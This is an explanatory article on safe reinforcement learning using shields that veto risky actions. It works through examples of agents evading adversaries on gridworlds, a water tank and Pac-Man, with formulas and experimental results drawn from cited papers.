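# Safe reinforcement learning by vetoing risky actions in the presence of an adversary

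## How an action veto works

An action veto is a rule that stops a reinforcement learning agent from taking an action that risks a defined harm. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that scored well. The method has produced programs that play Go and video games, and engineers have begun to use it in robotics and autonomous driving. But a drone that learns to avoid buildings by crashing into them is expensive to train, and the method does not guarantee that it won't crash again after training.

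A shield applies a veto at every step, using a model of what could happen next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists shielding as one of three approaches to safe learning. The other two are changing the reward to penalize harm and adding a separate score for harm alone, with a limit on it.

A veto can reduce task success because the blocked action may have been the quickest way to the goal, and an agent that is constantly vetoed may never reach it. The main practical question about vetoes is how much task success is lost for a given degree of caution. Gridworlds, which are small boards of square cells, suit this question well because researchers can count every harm and success on them.

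### States, actions and rewards

An agent and an adversary each move one cell at a time on a board, and the agent tries to reach a goal cell. A *state* describes the whole situation, here the agent's cell and the adversary's cell. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. After each action, the environment returns the next state and a *reward*, a single number. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision (ending up in the same cell as the adversary) and −1 for any other step. The −1, called the step cost, makes a short route score better than a long one. An *episode* is one run, from the starting cell until the agent reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time.

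*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small Pac-Man game with a similar reward scheme as a teaching example. The agent receives 100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise. Avoiding the ghost is a separate requirement, not part of the reward. Designers who rely on a veto tend to think about harm in this way.

A *Markov decision process* is the formal version of such a game. It consists of the states, the actions available in each state, the probability of every next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This assumption fails if an adversary walks back and forth along a corridor and the state records only its cell, because its next move also depends on which way it was walking.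 Adding its direction to the state makes the assumption hold again.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 at $t = 3$ counts as 72.9. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

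### Learning what each action is worth

The *action value*, or Q-value, of action $a$ in state $s$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. On a small board, the agent can store these values in a table. With 36 possible positions for the agent, 36 for the adversary and four moves, the table has 5,184 entries.

Q-learning fills in the table from experience. After each step the agent adjusts one entry:

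$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The new state is $s'$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. The bracket holds the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one. Suppose the entry for "right" is 40, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent moves right and receives the step reward of −1, and the best entry in the new state is 70. The fresh estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 70 = 62, so the entry rises by half of the gap, from 40 to 51. If the same move keeps having the same result, the entry climbs towards 62. When a step ends the episode, there is no next action, so the fresh estimate is just the reward.

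The agent also needs to explore. Under *epsilon-greedy* exploration, it takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value, as in the standard algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Some such randomness is necessary because, according to *Reward Machines* (2020), tabular Q-learning is sure to reach an optimal policy in the limit only if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, which includes the pairs that end in a collision.

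### One decision, with and without a veto

Now suppose the adversary is two cells to the agent's right, with one empty cell between them, and both move at the same time. The agent has trained for a while but has never collided in this state, so its table still ranks the short route through the gap highest.

| Action | Q-value | Could the adversary enter that cell now? | Unguarded agent | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
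|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | Yes | Executes it | Leaves it off the list | Vetoes it after the agent proposes it |
| Down | 54 | No | | On the list; the agent picks it | Executes it as the replacement |
| Up | 47 | No | | On the list | |
| Left | 45 | No | | On the list | |

Without a shield, the agent goes right because 62 is the largest number in the column, and it may collide. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, and the agent picks "down", the highest-valued action on the list. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first. The agent's *proposed action* is "right", the shield vetoes it, and the *executed action* is "down". Using the action the agent values next most highly as the *replacement action* is called second-best selection.

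Both shields produce the same move here, but a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several popular algorithms have versions that can do this, and that a post-shield is generally easier to fit because it overwrites the agent's choice. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that a post-shield even works on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

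Second-best selection can also choose an unsafe action, a problem that a pre-shield avoids. If the adversary is instead in the cell diagonally below and to the right of the agent, it can reach both "right" and "down". The rule in Nouwou Mindom and colleagues replaces the best action with the second-best without checking the replacement, so it would send the agent down into danger. In Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent instead submits a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

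Alshiekh and colleagues call a pre-shield "preemptive" and a post-shield "post-posed". *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that is active while the agent learns and "post-shield" for one added only afterwards, so its comparison of the two is partly about training.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the post-shield executes the proposed action if every state that could follow is one from which a backup controller can still keep the system safe. Otherwise, it executes an action from the backup controller. According to the paper, a shield that waits until the last moment to intervene may leave the system oscillating at the edge of the safe region. On a board, an agent might step towards a blocked corridor and back until time runs out.

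The designer chooses whether a veto rule is *permissive*, blocking few actions, or *conservative*, blocking many. The rule in the table is permissive because it blocks only one of the four moves. If the designer required each move to end more than three cells from the adversary's current position, the rule would block all four moves and leave the agent with no action. Könighofer and colleagues say that, formally, no shield exists in such cases, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement.

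### Why a penalty is not enough

Without a veto, the −100 penalty teaches the agent to avoid a collision only after one has happened. If the agent goes right and collides, the update moves the table entry for "right" from 62 to 62 + 0.5 × (−100 − 62) = −19, and "right" drops to last place. This corrects only one of the 5,184 entries, and a plain table carries nothing over from one adversary position to another.

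Even a fully trained agent may keep taking the risk, because the expected gain can outweigh a finite penalty. If the adversary steps into the gap with probability $p$, and "right" is worth 62 when it does not, the expected value of "right" is 62(1 − $p$) − 100$p$, or 62 − 162$p$. This exceeds the 54 for "down" whenever $p$ is below about 4.9%, so the agent will accept any collision risk below that threshold to avoid a detour. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.75%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

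*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates a penalty large enough to rank every unsafe action below every safe one. An unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within a known number of steps, which limits how much reward the agent can collect before the penalty starts. A safe action guarantees at least the minimum reward at every step forever. The penalty is large enough when it makes the highest possible return from an unsafe action lower than the return a safe action guarantees. This argument assumes that each action has one definite outcome, which is no longer true when an unpredictable adversary can affect the result.

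Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They begin with a chain of four states in which each step costs 1, an unsafe state lies one step from the start and the goal lies two steps away. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than an ordinary step, the best policy is to walk straight into it, since that ends the episode sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 before the goal becomes the better destination. Their general formula for the threshold is

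$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,D/C\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that do finish. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, from 1 in a deterministic task down to 0 where they have no effect. For the chain the formula gives −2, as it should. As $C$ approaches 0 the required penalty grows without limit.

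This addresses the second problem, though "safe" here means the lowest achievable probability of harm, which may be well above zero. It does little about the first problem. Computing $D$ and $C$ requires knowledge of the environment that a learning agent lacks, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. In a random environment, the estimate grows each time the agent enters an unsafe state.

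Large penalties also hinder learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 on a small board with a lava cell. The large ones slowed learning, while the small ones left the agent unsafe. On a 9 by 9 board, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shielded agent reached the top score but an unshielded agent with a large penalty never did. Brorholt and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five control problems, including an industrial oil pump and a car following another car. Higher penalties made the unshielded agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

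Limiting a separate harm score does not guarantee safety either. The limit applies to an average over many runs, and Goodall and colleagues note that a common family of methods that use such limits often exceeds them during training.

A veto can prevent even the first collision in training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a demonstration in which one drone delivers a package while a second drone tries to hit it. Over five training runs, the unshielded learner eventually learned to dodge and ended with a reward similar to the shielded learner's. The shielded learner never collided and reached that reward in a fraction of the time. A shield requires a model that describes the danger in advance, and it will not protect the agent from a danger the model omits. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable.

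### Who the adversary is

The right veto depends on the adversary. The easiest adversary is a patrol on a fixed route, such as those used by Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, which move back and forth over three or five cells near the goal. If the designer knows the route, the shield only has to block moves into the cell that the patrol will enter next.

A Markov decision process can model an opponent that moves at random by including its behavior in the transition probabilities. The designer then knows only how likely the opponent is to enter each cell, and has to choose a tolerable level of risk.

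A *learning adversary* adapts to the agent. The one in Nouwou Mindom and colleagues' work also uses Q-learning, and receives a reward of 100 for each collision and nothing otherwise. As the adversary improves, probabilities estimated from its past moves become outdated. Even a strong agent can be unsafe. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work in which a player with an adversarial policy easily beat a well-trained opponent. One response, used by the shield in the drone demonstration, is to drop the probabilities and block every action that a legal move by the adversary could make unsafe.

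Other attackers corrupt what the agent observes or does without appearing on the board. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that under the worst attack on observations, ordinary deterministic policies can fail and a policy that is best in every state may not exist. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two models of attacks on actions. In one, the attacker's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability, and in the other, the executed action is a blend of both. Either kind of attack can get around a veto, because the shield may check the wrong state if it reads the same corrupted sensor as the agent, or approve an action that the attacker then alters.

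*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that training against an attacker that is too aggressive can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while training against one that is too weak adds little robustness.

### Harm avoided and task success

A veto can be evaluated by its *collision rate*, the share of episodes that end with the agent and the adversary in the same cell, and its *task success rate*, the share in which the agent reaches its goal. An episode can also end when time runs out, so a lower collision rate does not always mean a higher success rate. If a veto prevents 40 collisions in 100 episodes, the agent may reach its goal in all 40 of those episodes or run out of time in all of them.

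The collision rate alone doesn't show whether an agent performs well, because an agent can avoid collisions without ever reaching the goal. If the adversary patrols near the goal, an agent that stays in its starting corner has a collision rate of zero and a success rate of zero. An adversary that hunts would force the agent to keep moving, but the agent could get the same two scores just by fleeing. Total reward does not always reveal the problem either. With a step cost of 1 and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that dodges for a whole episode collects −100, the same as it would have received for colliding on its first move. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues saw this problem on a 6 by 6 board, where the second-best rule they tried kept their agent away from a learning adversary at the expense of reaching the goal.

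## Blocking every action an adversary could exploit

An absolute veto permits an action only if the agent can still avoid harm afterwards, whatever the adversary does. It ignores how likely the adversary's moves are, so a move the adversary makes once in a million steps counts as much as one it makes every time. The shield keeps the agent inside the *winning region*, a game theory term for the states from which the agent can avoid harm forever.

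### Why checking one step ahead fails

Suppose an agent and a pursuer share a board of eight cells. Six of the cells form a ring, and the other two, A and B, form a dead end that opens onto cell 1.

```
    3 --- 2
   /       \
  4         1 --- A --- B
   \       /
    5 --- 6
```

In each turn, the agent moves first, then the pursuer. Each may step to a neighboring cell or stay put. As before, a collision ends the episode.

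A simple veto would check only the pursuer's next reply, and block any move that ends on the pursuer's cell or next to it. Say the agent is in cell 1 and the pursuer is in cell 2. Stepping into A passes this check, because A is two steps away from the pursuer. But the pursuer then steps into cell 1 and the agent can't get out. If it retreats to B, the pursuer follows it into A and catches it a turn later.

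Looking three turns ahead would catch this mistake, but any fixed number of turns can miss a long enough dead end. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge.

### From a safety rule to a list of permitted actions

The method of Alshiekh and colleagues computes the winning region without a limit on how far ahead it looks. Their running example is a 100-liter hot water tank with an inflow valve that a controller opens and closes. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, and between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save heating energy and has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The shield treats the uncertain flow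 of water as an opponent, even though this example has no pursuer.

The designer first writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the tank has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)\\
&\wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)\\
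&\wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line means that a valve that is open now and closed one second from now must stay closed for two more seconds. The third line sets the same requirement for opening. The method accepts only safety rules, which are rules whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. For example, it accepts "the tank never overflows" but not "the agent eventually reaches its goal", because after any finite delay the agent might still get there.

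Software then translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a simple machine that changes state as it reads the events of each step and enters an error state as soon as a step breaks the rule. Besides the error state, the tank's automaton has six states that record whether the valve is open and how recently it switched. In one of the gridworlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count how many steps in a row the robot has been there.

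The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse model, without probabilities, of which observations can follow each action. The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each liter of water, and leaves out the heater because it has no effect on overflow. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions the temperature and the goal position as features that a delivery drone's model can omit. The abstraction must allow every behavior of the real environment, but it may allow others too.

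The next step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player *safety game*. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 states for the tank. The game also has an error state and a state that Alshiekh and colleagues call "paradise", for when the environment does something the abstraction rules out. In each round, the environment picks an observation, such as a new water level, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never enters the error state.

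An algorithm solves the game by working backwards. It starts with all states except the error state, and removes every state in which some observation would leave the system without an action that leads to a remaining state. Each removal can turn further states into losing ones, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i \mid \forall\, l \in L\;\; \exists\, a \in A:\ \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

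Here $F$ is the set of safe game states, $L$ the possible observations, $A$ the actions, and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. The final set $W$ is the winning region. The process always ends because the number of states is finite, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

In state $g$ after observation $l$, an action $a$ is permitted if and only if $\delta(g,l,a)$ lies in $W$. Either a pre-shield or a post-shield can enforce this rule.

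The resulting shield keeps the tank's valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters. Opening it at 94 liters commits the controller to three seconds of inflow at 2 liters per second, which would bring the level to 100 if nothing flowed out. A one-step check would allow the valve to open at 97 liters, since the level can't get beyond 99 within a second. The shield also keeps the valve from closing when the level is below 4 liters, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3. Both limits follow from the rule and the flow rates, and computing the shield took less than a second. A shield for a 15 by 9 gridworld with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds to compute.

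### The dead end, worked through

The same procedure works on the board with the pursuer. There are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of positions, and 8 of them are collisions. Since the agent moves first here, a state survives a round if the agent has at least one move after which every reply by the pursuer leads to a surviving state. In the table, (A, 1) means the agent is in A, the pursuer is in cell 1 and it is the agent's turn.

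| Round | States that drop out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B, A) | The agent is at the tip with the pursuer next to it |
| 2 | (A, 1), (B, 1) | The pursuer blocks the exit |
| 3 | (A, 2), (A, 6), (B, 2), (B, 6) | The pursuer can reach cell 1 in time to block the exit |
| 4 | (B, 3), (B, 5) | By the time the agent is back in A, the pursuer is next to cell 1 |
| 5 | None | |

Nine states drop out in addition to the collisions, which leaves a winning region of 47.

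On the ring, the shield blocks the same moves as the one-step check, those that end on the pursuer's cell or next to it, because the agent can evade a pursuer that is no faster than itself forever. The two rules differ at the dead end. From cell 1, the shield lets the agent enter A only when the pursuer is in cell 4, on the opposite side of the ring, while the one-step check would also allow the move with the pursuer in 2, 3, 5 or 6. The shield never permits the move from A to B, because an agent in B can escape only if the pursuer is in cell 4 on the agent's next turn, and a pursuer that sees the agent enter B can always avoid that cell.

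Suppose the agent's task is to fetch an item from B and carry it back to the ring. If the agent starts outside B, the shield never lets it reach the item. Its collision rate and task success rate are both zero, and no amount of training will change that. The veto is necessary because a pursuer that plays well can trap any agent that enters B. If the item is in A instead, the agent can fetch it while the pursuer is in cell 4, but a pursuer that waits in cell 1 can prevent this forever.

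The result would be different if the pursuer were a patrol that walks around the ring in one direction and never enters the dead end. A model that included this would let the agent fetch the item from B, wait in the dead end until the patrol had passed cell 1, and leave. Task success could then rise from 0 to 100% on the same board under the same safety rule. How much an absolute veto reduces task success depends largely on how much freedom the adversary has in the model.

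The effect of an absolute veto also depends on the board. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested one on a gridworld where the adversary walks a fixed patrol route. Their software built the shield without using the route, as if the adversary were actively trying to catch the agent. The shielded agent still quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary well, and its reward stayed low throughout training. Overestimating the adversary evidently hindered the shielded agent little, presumably because it could take other routes. The software stores every state individually, which limits it to small boards.

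### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first, *correctness*, means that the agent never breaks the safety rule and always has at least one permitted action, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. The proof assumes that the play starts in the winning region, which contains no error state. From any state in the region, whatever the next observation is, at least one action keeps the play in the region, and the shield permits only such actions. The play therefore never reaches an error state. If the agent starts outside the region, no shield can guarantee safety.

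*Minimal interference* means that no shield with the same guarantee could block fewer actions. The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a state outside the winning region, where the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps using only behavior that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which all such behavior has positive probability. This environment is consistent with the abstraction and with everything the agent has seen so far, so the agent might be in it. In that environment, the blocked action carries some chance of a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards, so any shield that permitted it would lose its guarantee.

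*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of strategies: a minimally interfering shield allows everything that any winning strategy would allow. It therefore never overrides an agent that already behaves safely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive once the rule tolerates a small probability of harm.

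A shield is minimally interfering only relative to its abstraction. If the abstraction treats a patrol on a fixed route as a pursuer that can move freely, the shield still counts as minimally interfering, even though it blocks moves that are safe against the actual patrol.

Leaving out something the adversary can do is more dangerous than adding something it can't. Suppose the pursuer on the ring can occasionally dash two cells in one turn, and the designer doesn't know this. The shield lets the agent finish its move two cells from the pursuer, and a dash then catches it. When an observation contradicts the abstraction, the game of Alshiekh and colleagues moves permanently to the paradise state, which counts as a win for the system because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Every action from that state counts as winning, so after a single dash that missed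 the agent, the shield would permit every action for the rest of the episode.

A designer can add a fallback for unexpected states. When no action meets the safety requirement, Pranger and Könighofer's software permits only the least risky actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a preset action such as braking or landing, but neither fallback restores the guarantee.

Another response is to repair the rule. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks one of the two requirements, and the shield's behavior is undefined.

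Their system monitors the environment for events that contradict the designer's assumptions. When it detects one, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. If no shield exists under the weaker assumptions, it also weakens the safety requirements and computes a new shield from the result. On the mine pump and the video game Seaquest, agents with this system followed the current rules and earned nearly the best possible reward.

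The approach has two drawbacks against a pursuer. The repair can start only after the adversary has done something unexpected, and that first unexpected action may cause a collision. Following the current rules is also a weaker guarantee if the system has already weakened those rules.

### When the agent sees only part of the board

The shields described so far require the adversary's location. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) extends the absolute veto to agents that lack this information. It models the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives an observation that may fit several states.

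The shield then has to track the *belief support*, the set of states the agent could be in, given its actions and observations so far. It doesn't need to know how likely each state is. Carr and colleagues use an earlier theorem that if the agent can win from one probability distribution over a set of states, it can win from every distribution over exactly that set. After each step, the shield works out which states could follow from the current set and discards those that contradict the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still win from every set that could result.

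On the ring, suppose the agent is in cell 1, can see only neighboring cells, and knows that the pursuer is in cell 4. The shield allows it to enter A. If the agent waits one turn and doesn't see the pursuer, the pursuer could be in 3, 4 or 5. Entering A would be fatal if the pursuer were in 3 or 5, so the shield now blocks the move, even if the pursuer never left cell 4.

Tracking sets takes a lot of computation because the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of cells. On the eight-cell board, an agent that knows its own position may have to distinguish 8 × 255 = 2,040 situations instead of 64. On a 6 by 6 board the number is about 2.5 trillion, though most never arise in play. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this growth by assembling a shield from smaller ones.

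Carr and colleagues also require that the agent, besides avoiding harm, remain able to reach its goal with probability 1. This stops it from entering safe places where it could get stuck. The shield cannot force the agent to reach the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually get there, though there is no limit on how long this takes. Under this rule, no shield exists for the task of fetching the item from B, and the designer learns this before training starts. If the rule only forbade collisions, the agent would circle the ring forever.

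The stronger rule needs a more accurate model. A model that includes impossible moves can still be used to guarantee that the agent avoids harm. But guaranteeing that the goal stays reachable requires a model with exactly the possible moves, since an impossible move might be the only route to the goal. Neither guarantee requires knowing how probable each move is.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six gridworld tasks. The sizes and computing times come from the appendix by Carr and colleagues.

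| Task | What the agent has to do | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps without knowing its exact position | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross the board on limited fuel, with noisy readings of position and fuel | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Find out which rocks are valuable, collect one and deliver it | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door while evading a faster robot, with a limited range of vision | 4,232 | 142 s |
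| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner past patrols that move at an uncertain speed | 5,976 | 167 s |

Their main learning algorithm was REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly to make the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and counted the episodes that violated the safety rule, averaging the counts over the six tasks. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often.

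| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agents broke the rule in 63% of training episodes. The shielded agents never broke it, as the theory predicts, since the shield's model matched the environment. More surprisingly, there were only five violations when the shield was gradually removed. This suggests that the agents had learned most of the shield's restrictions themselves, though an absolute veto would have allowed no violations.

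Giving an agent more information about the hidden state did not work as well as vetoing its risky actions. On Obstacle, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have permitted. It still performed far worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations.

The shield improved task success more on Obstacle than on Evade. On Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. On Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door only from about 1% to 8%, and it barely helped a learning agent. The benefit was small because most of the moves the shield blocked there were very unlikely to cause a collision.

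On Refuel, the shield hurt performance when episodes were very short. It made the agent turn back to recharge whenever there was any chance of running out of fuel. An unshielded agent took that risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, although it sometimes ran out. The disadvantage faded in longer episodes, where the shielded agent had time for several attempts.

The most timid agent in these experiments had no shield. On Avoid, where an agent loses 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each step, it learned to stay in a corner that the patrols could not reach. It scored −100 per episode, while the best possible policy scores 991.

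Carr and colleagues' shield does much worse when observations are unreliable. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested it on four tasks in which the agent may misread its situation. They counted a run as stuck if the shield blocked every action. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which each observation almost identifies the state, 97% to 99% of runs ended safely. On a modified Obstacle, with 50 states but only three observations, 98% to 99% of runs got stuck. A modified Refuel had too many belief supports to compute a shield. On TaxiNet, in which an aircraft follows a runway's center line by camera, the winning region was empty, so the shield blocked the aircraft almost from the start.

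This happens because a belief support treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%. If the camera can occasionally confuse any two positions, nearly every action is unsafe in some state that the shield can't exclude. Scarbro and Mangal's own shield instead permits an action if it is likely enough to be safe. At its most cautious setting on TaxiNet, it got stuck in only 21.5% of runs, but the aircraft left the safe area in 25.5%.

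## Blocking actions whose risk is too high

An absolute veto is useless when every action carries some risk. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision with aircraft that fly erratically, and a sensor that almost never fails could still fail on the next step. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, while one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. A designer can instead estimate how likely each action is to lead to harm and block only those whose risk is too high.

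The simplest rule blocks any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, such as 1%. But if an adversary has cornered the agent and every action carries a risk of at least 5%, this rule blocks all of them. A *delta-shield* compares each action's risk with that of the safest one available, so the safest action always passes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues developed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020) for boards on which the adversaries move partly at random but follow patterns.

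### How a delta-shield works

Building the shield starts with a model of how each adversary behaves. Jansen and colleagues observe the adversary on small boards and count how often it takes each exit from a cell. Its choice may depend on where the agent is, but separate counts for every position of the agent would require too much data. They therefore group the agent's positions into zones relative to the adversary, such as "near and to the north", and assume that the adversary behaves the same way wherever the agent is within a zone. The estimated probability of a move is its share of the observed moves:

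$$B(v' \mid v, c) = \frac{h(v, v', c)}{\sum_{u} h(v, u, c)}$$

Here $h(v,v',c)$ is the number of times the adversary moved from cell $v$ to cell $v'$ while the agent was in zone $c$. Suppose a ghost in Pac-Man left a junction 100 times while the player was nearby to the north. If it went north 94 times, east 4 times and west twice, the model assigns these moves probabilities of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. Because the zones are relative, the model also works on larger boards of the same kind.

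A move that the adversary never made during the observations gets a probability of zero, so the shield treats it as impossible. Jansen and colleagues mention another way to turn counts into probabilities, the softmax function, which would give every move at least a small probability.

The next step combines the behavior models with the board to form a Markov decision process. Each state contains only the positions of the agent and the adversaries and whose turn it is. The states leave out the dots that Pac-Man collects because the dots affect the score but not safety. Each dot is either present or gone, so leaving one out halves the number of states. On the classic Pac-Man maze, this reduces the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

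Software then computes the *risk* of each action, meaning the probability of harm within a set number of steps if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

The right-hand side is the lowest risk available in that state. Delta ranges from 0, where the shield blocks nothing, to 1, where it allows only the safest actions.

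In the ghost example, suppose the agent has three moves. The first leads to a collision only if the ghost goes west, the second only if it goes east and the third only if it goes north, and there is no danger afterwards. Their risks are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.94. With a delta of 0.5, the shield permits risks of up to 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so it allows the first two moves and blocks the third. The table shows the highest permitted risk for other values of delta.

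| Lowest risk available | Delta = 1 | Delta = 0.5 | Delta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | No limit |

In the top row, the agent has an action with no risk, so only risk-free actions pass, however small delta is. The delta-shield then behaves like an absolute veto, except that it relies on an estimate of the adversary's behavior. In the bottom row, the shield is too permissive. The best move carries a risk of 30%, and a delta of 0.5 permits moves twice as dangerous.

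The shield calculates risk over only a limited number of steps. Over an unlimited run, the probability of harm is often 1 whatever the agent does, and if every action has a risk of 1, the rule blocks none of them. Errors in the behavior model also accumulate over long horizons. Jansen and colleagues use a horizon of 10 steps.

Even so, $10^{12}$ states are too many to analyze at once. The software therefore handles each decision separately and ignores adversaries that can't reach the agent within 10 steps. It also computes the risk from each adversary on its own and combines the results as if they were independent, so risks of 10% and 20% combine to 28%. This can underestimate the danger, because the best escape route from one ghost may lead to another.

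A strict shield can also stop the agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues propose lowering delta slightly when this happens and restoring it once progress resumes. The shield stores the risks in a table, so changing delta requires no new computation. But this doesn't help an agent that always has a risk-free alternative, such as waiting in a corner, because the shield then blocks every risky move until delta reaches zero (see the table above).

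### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the delta-shield on four Pac-Man mazes. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for getting caught. The agent used a simple form of Q-learning that estimated values from three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The figures below are averages over 300 training episodes.

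| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

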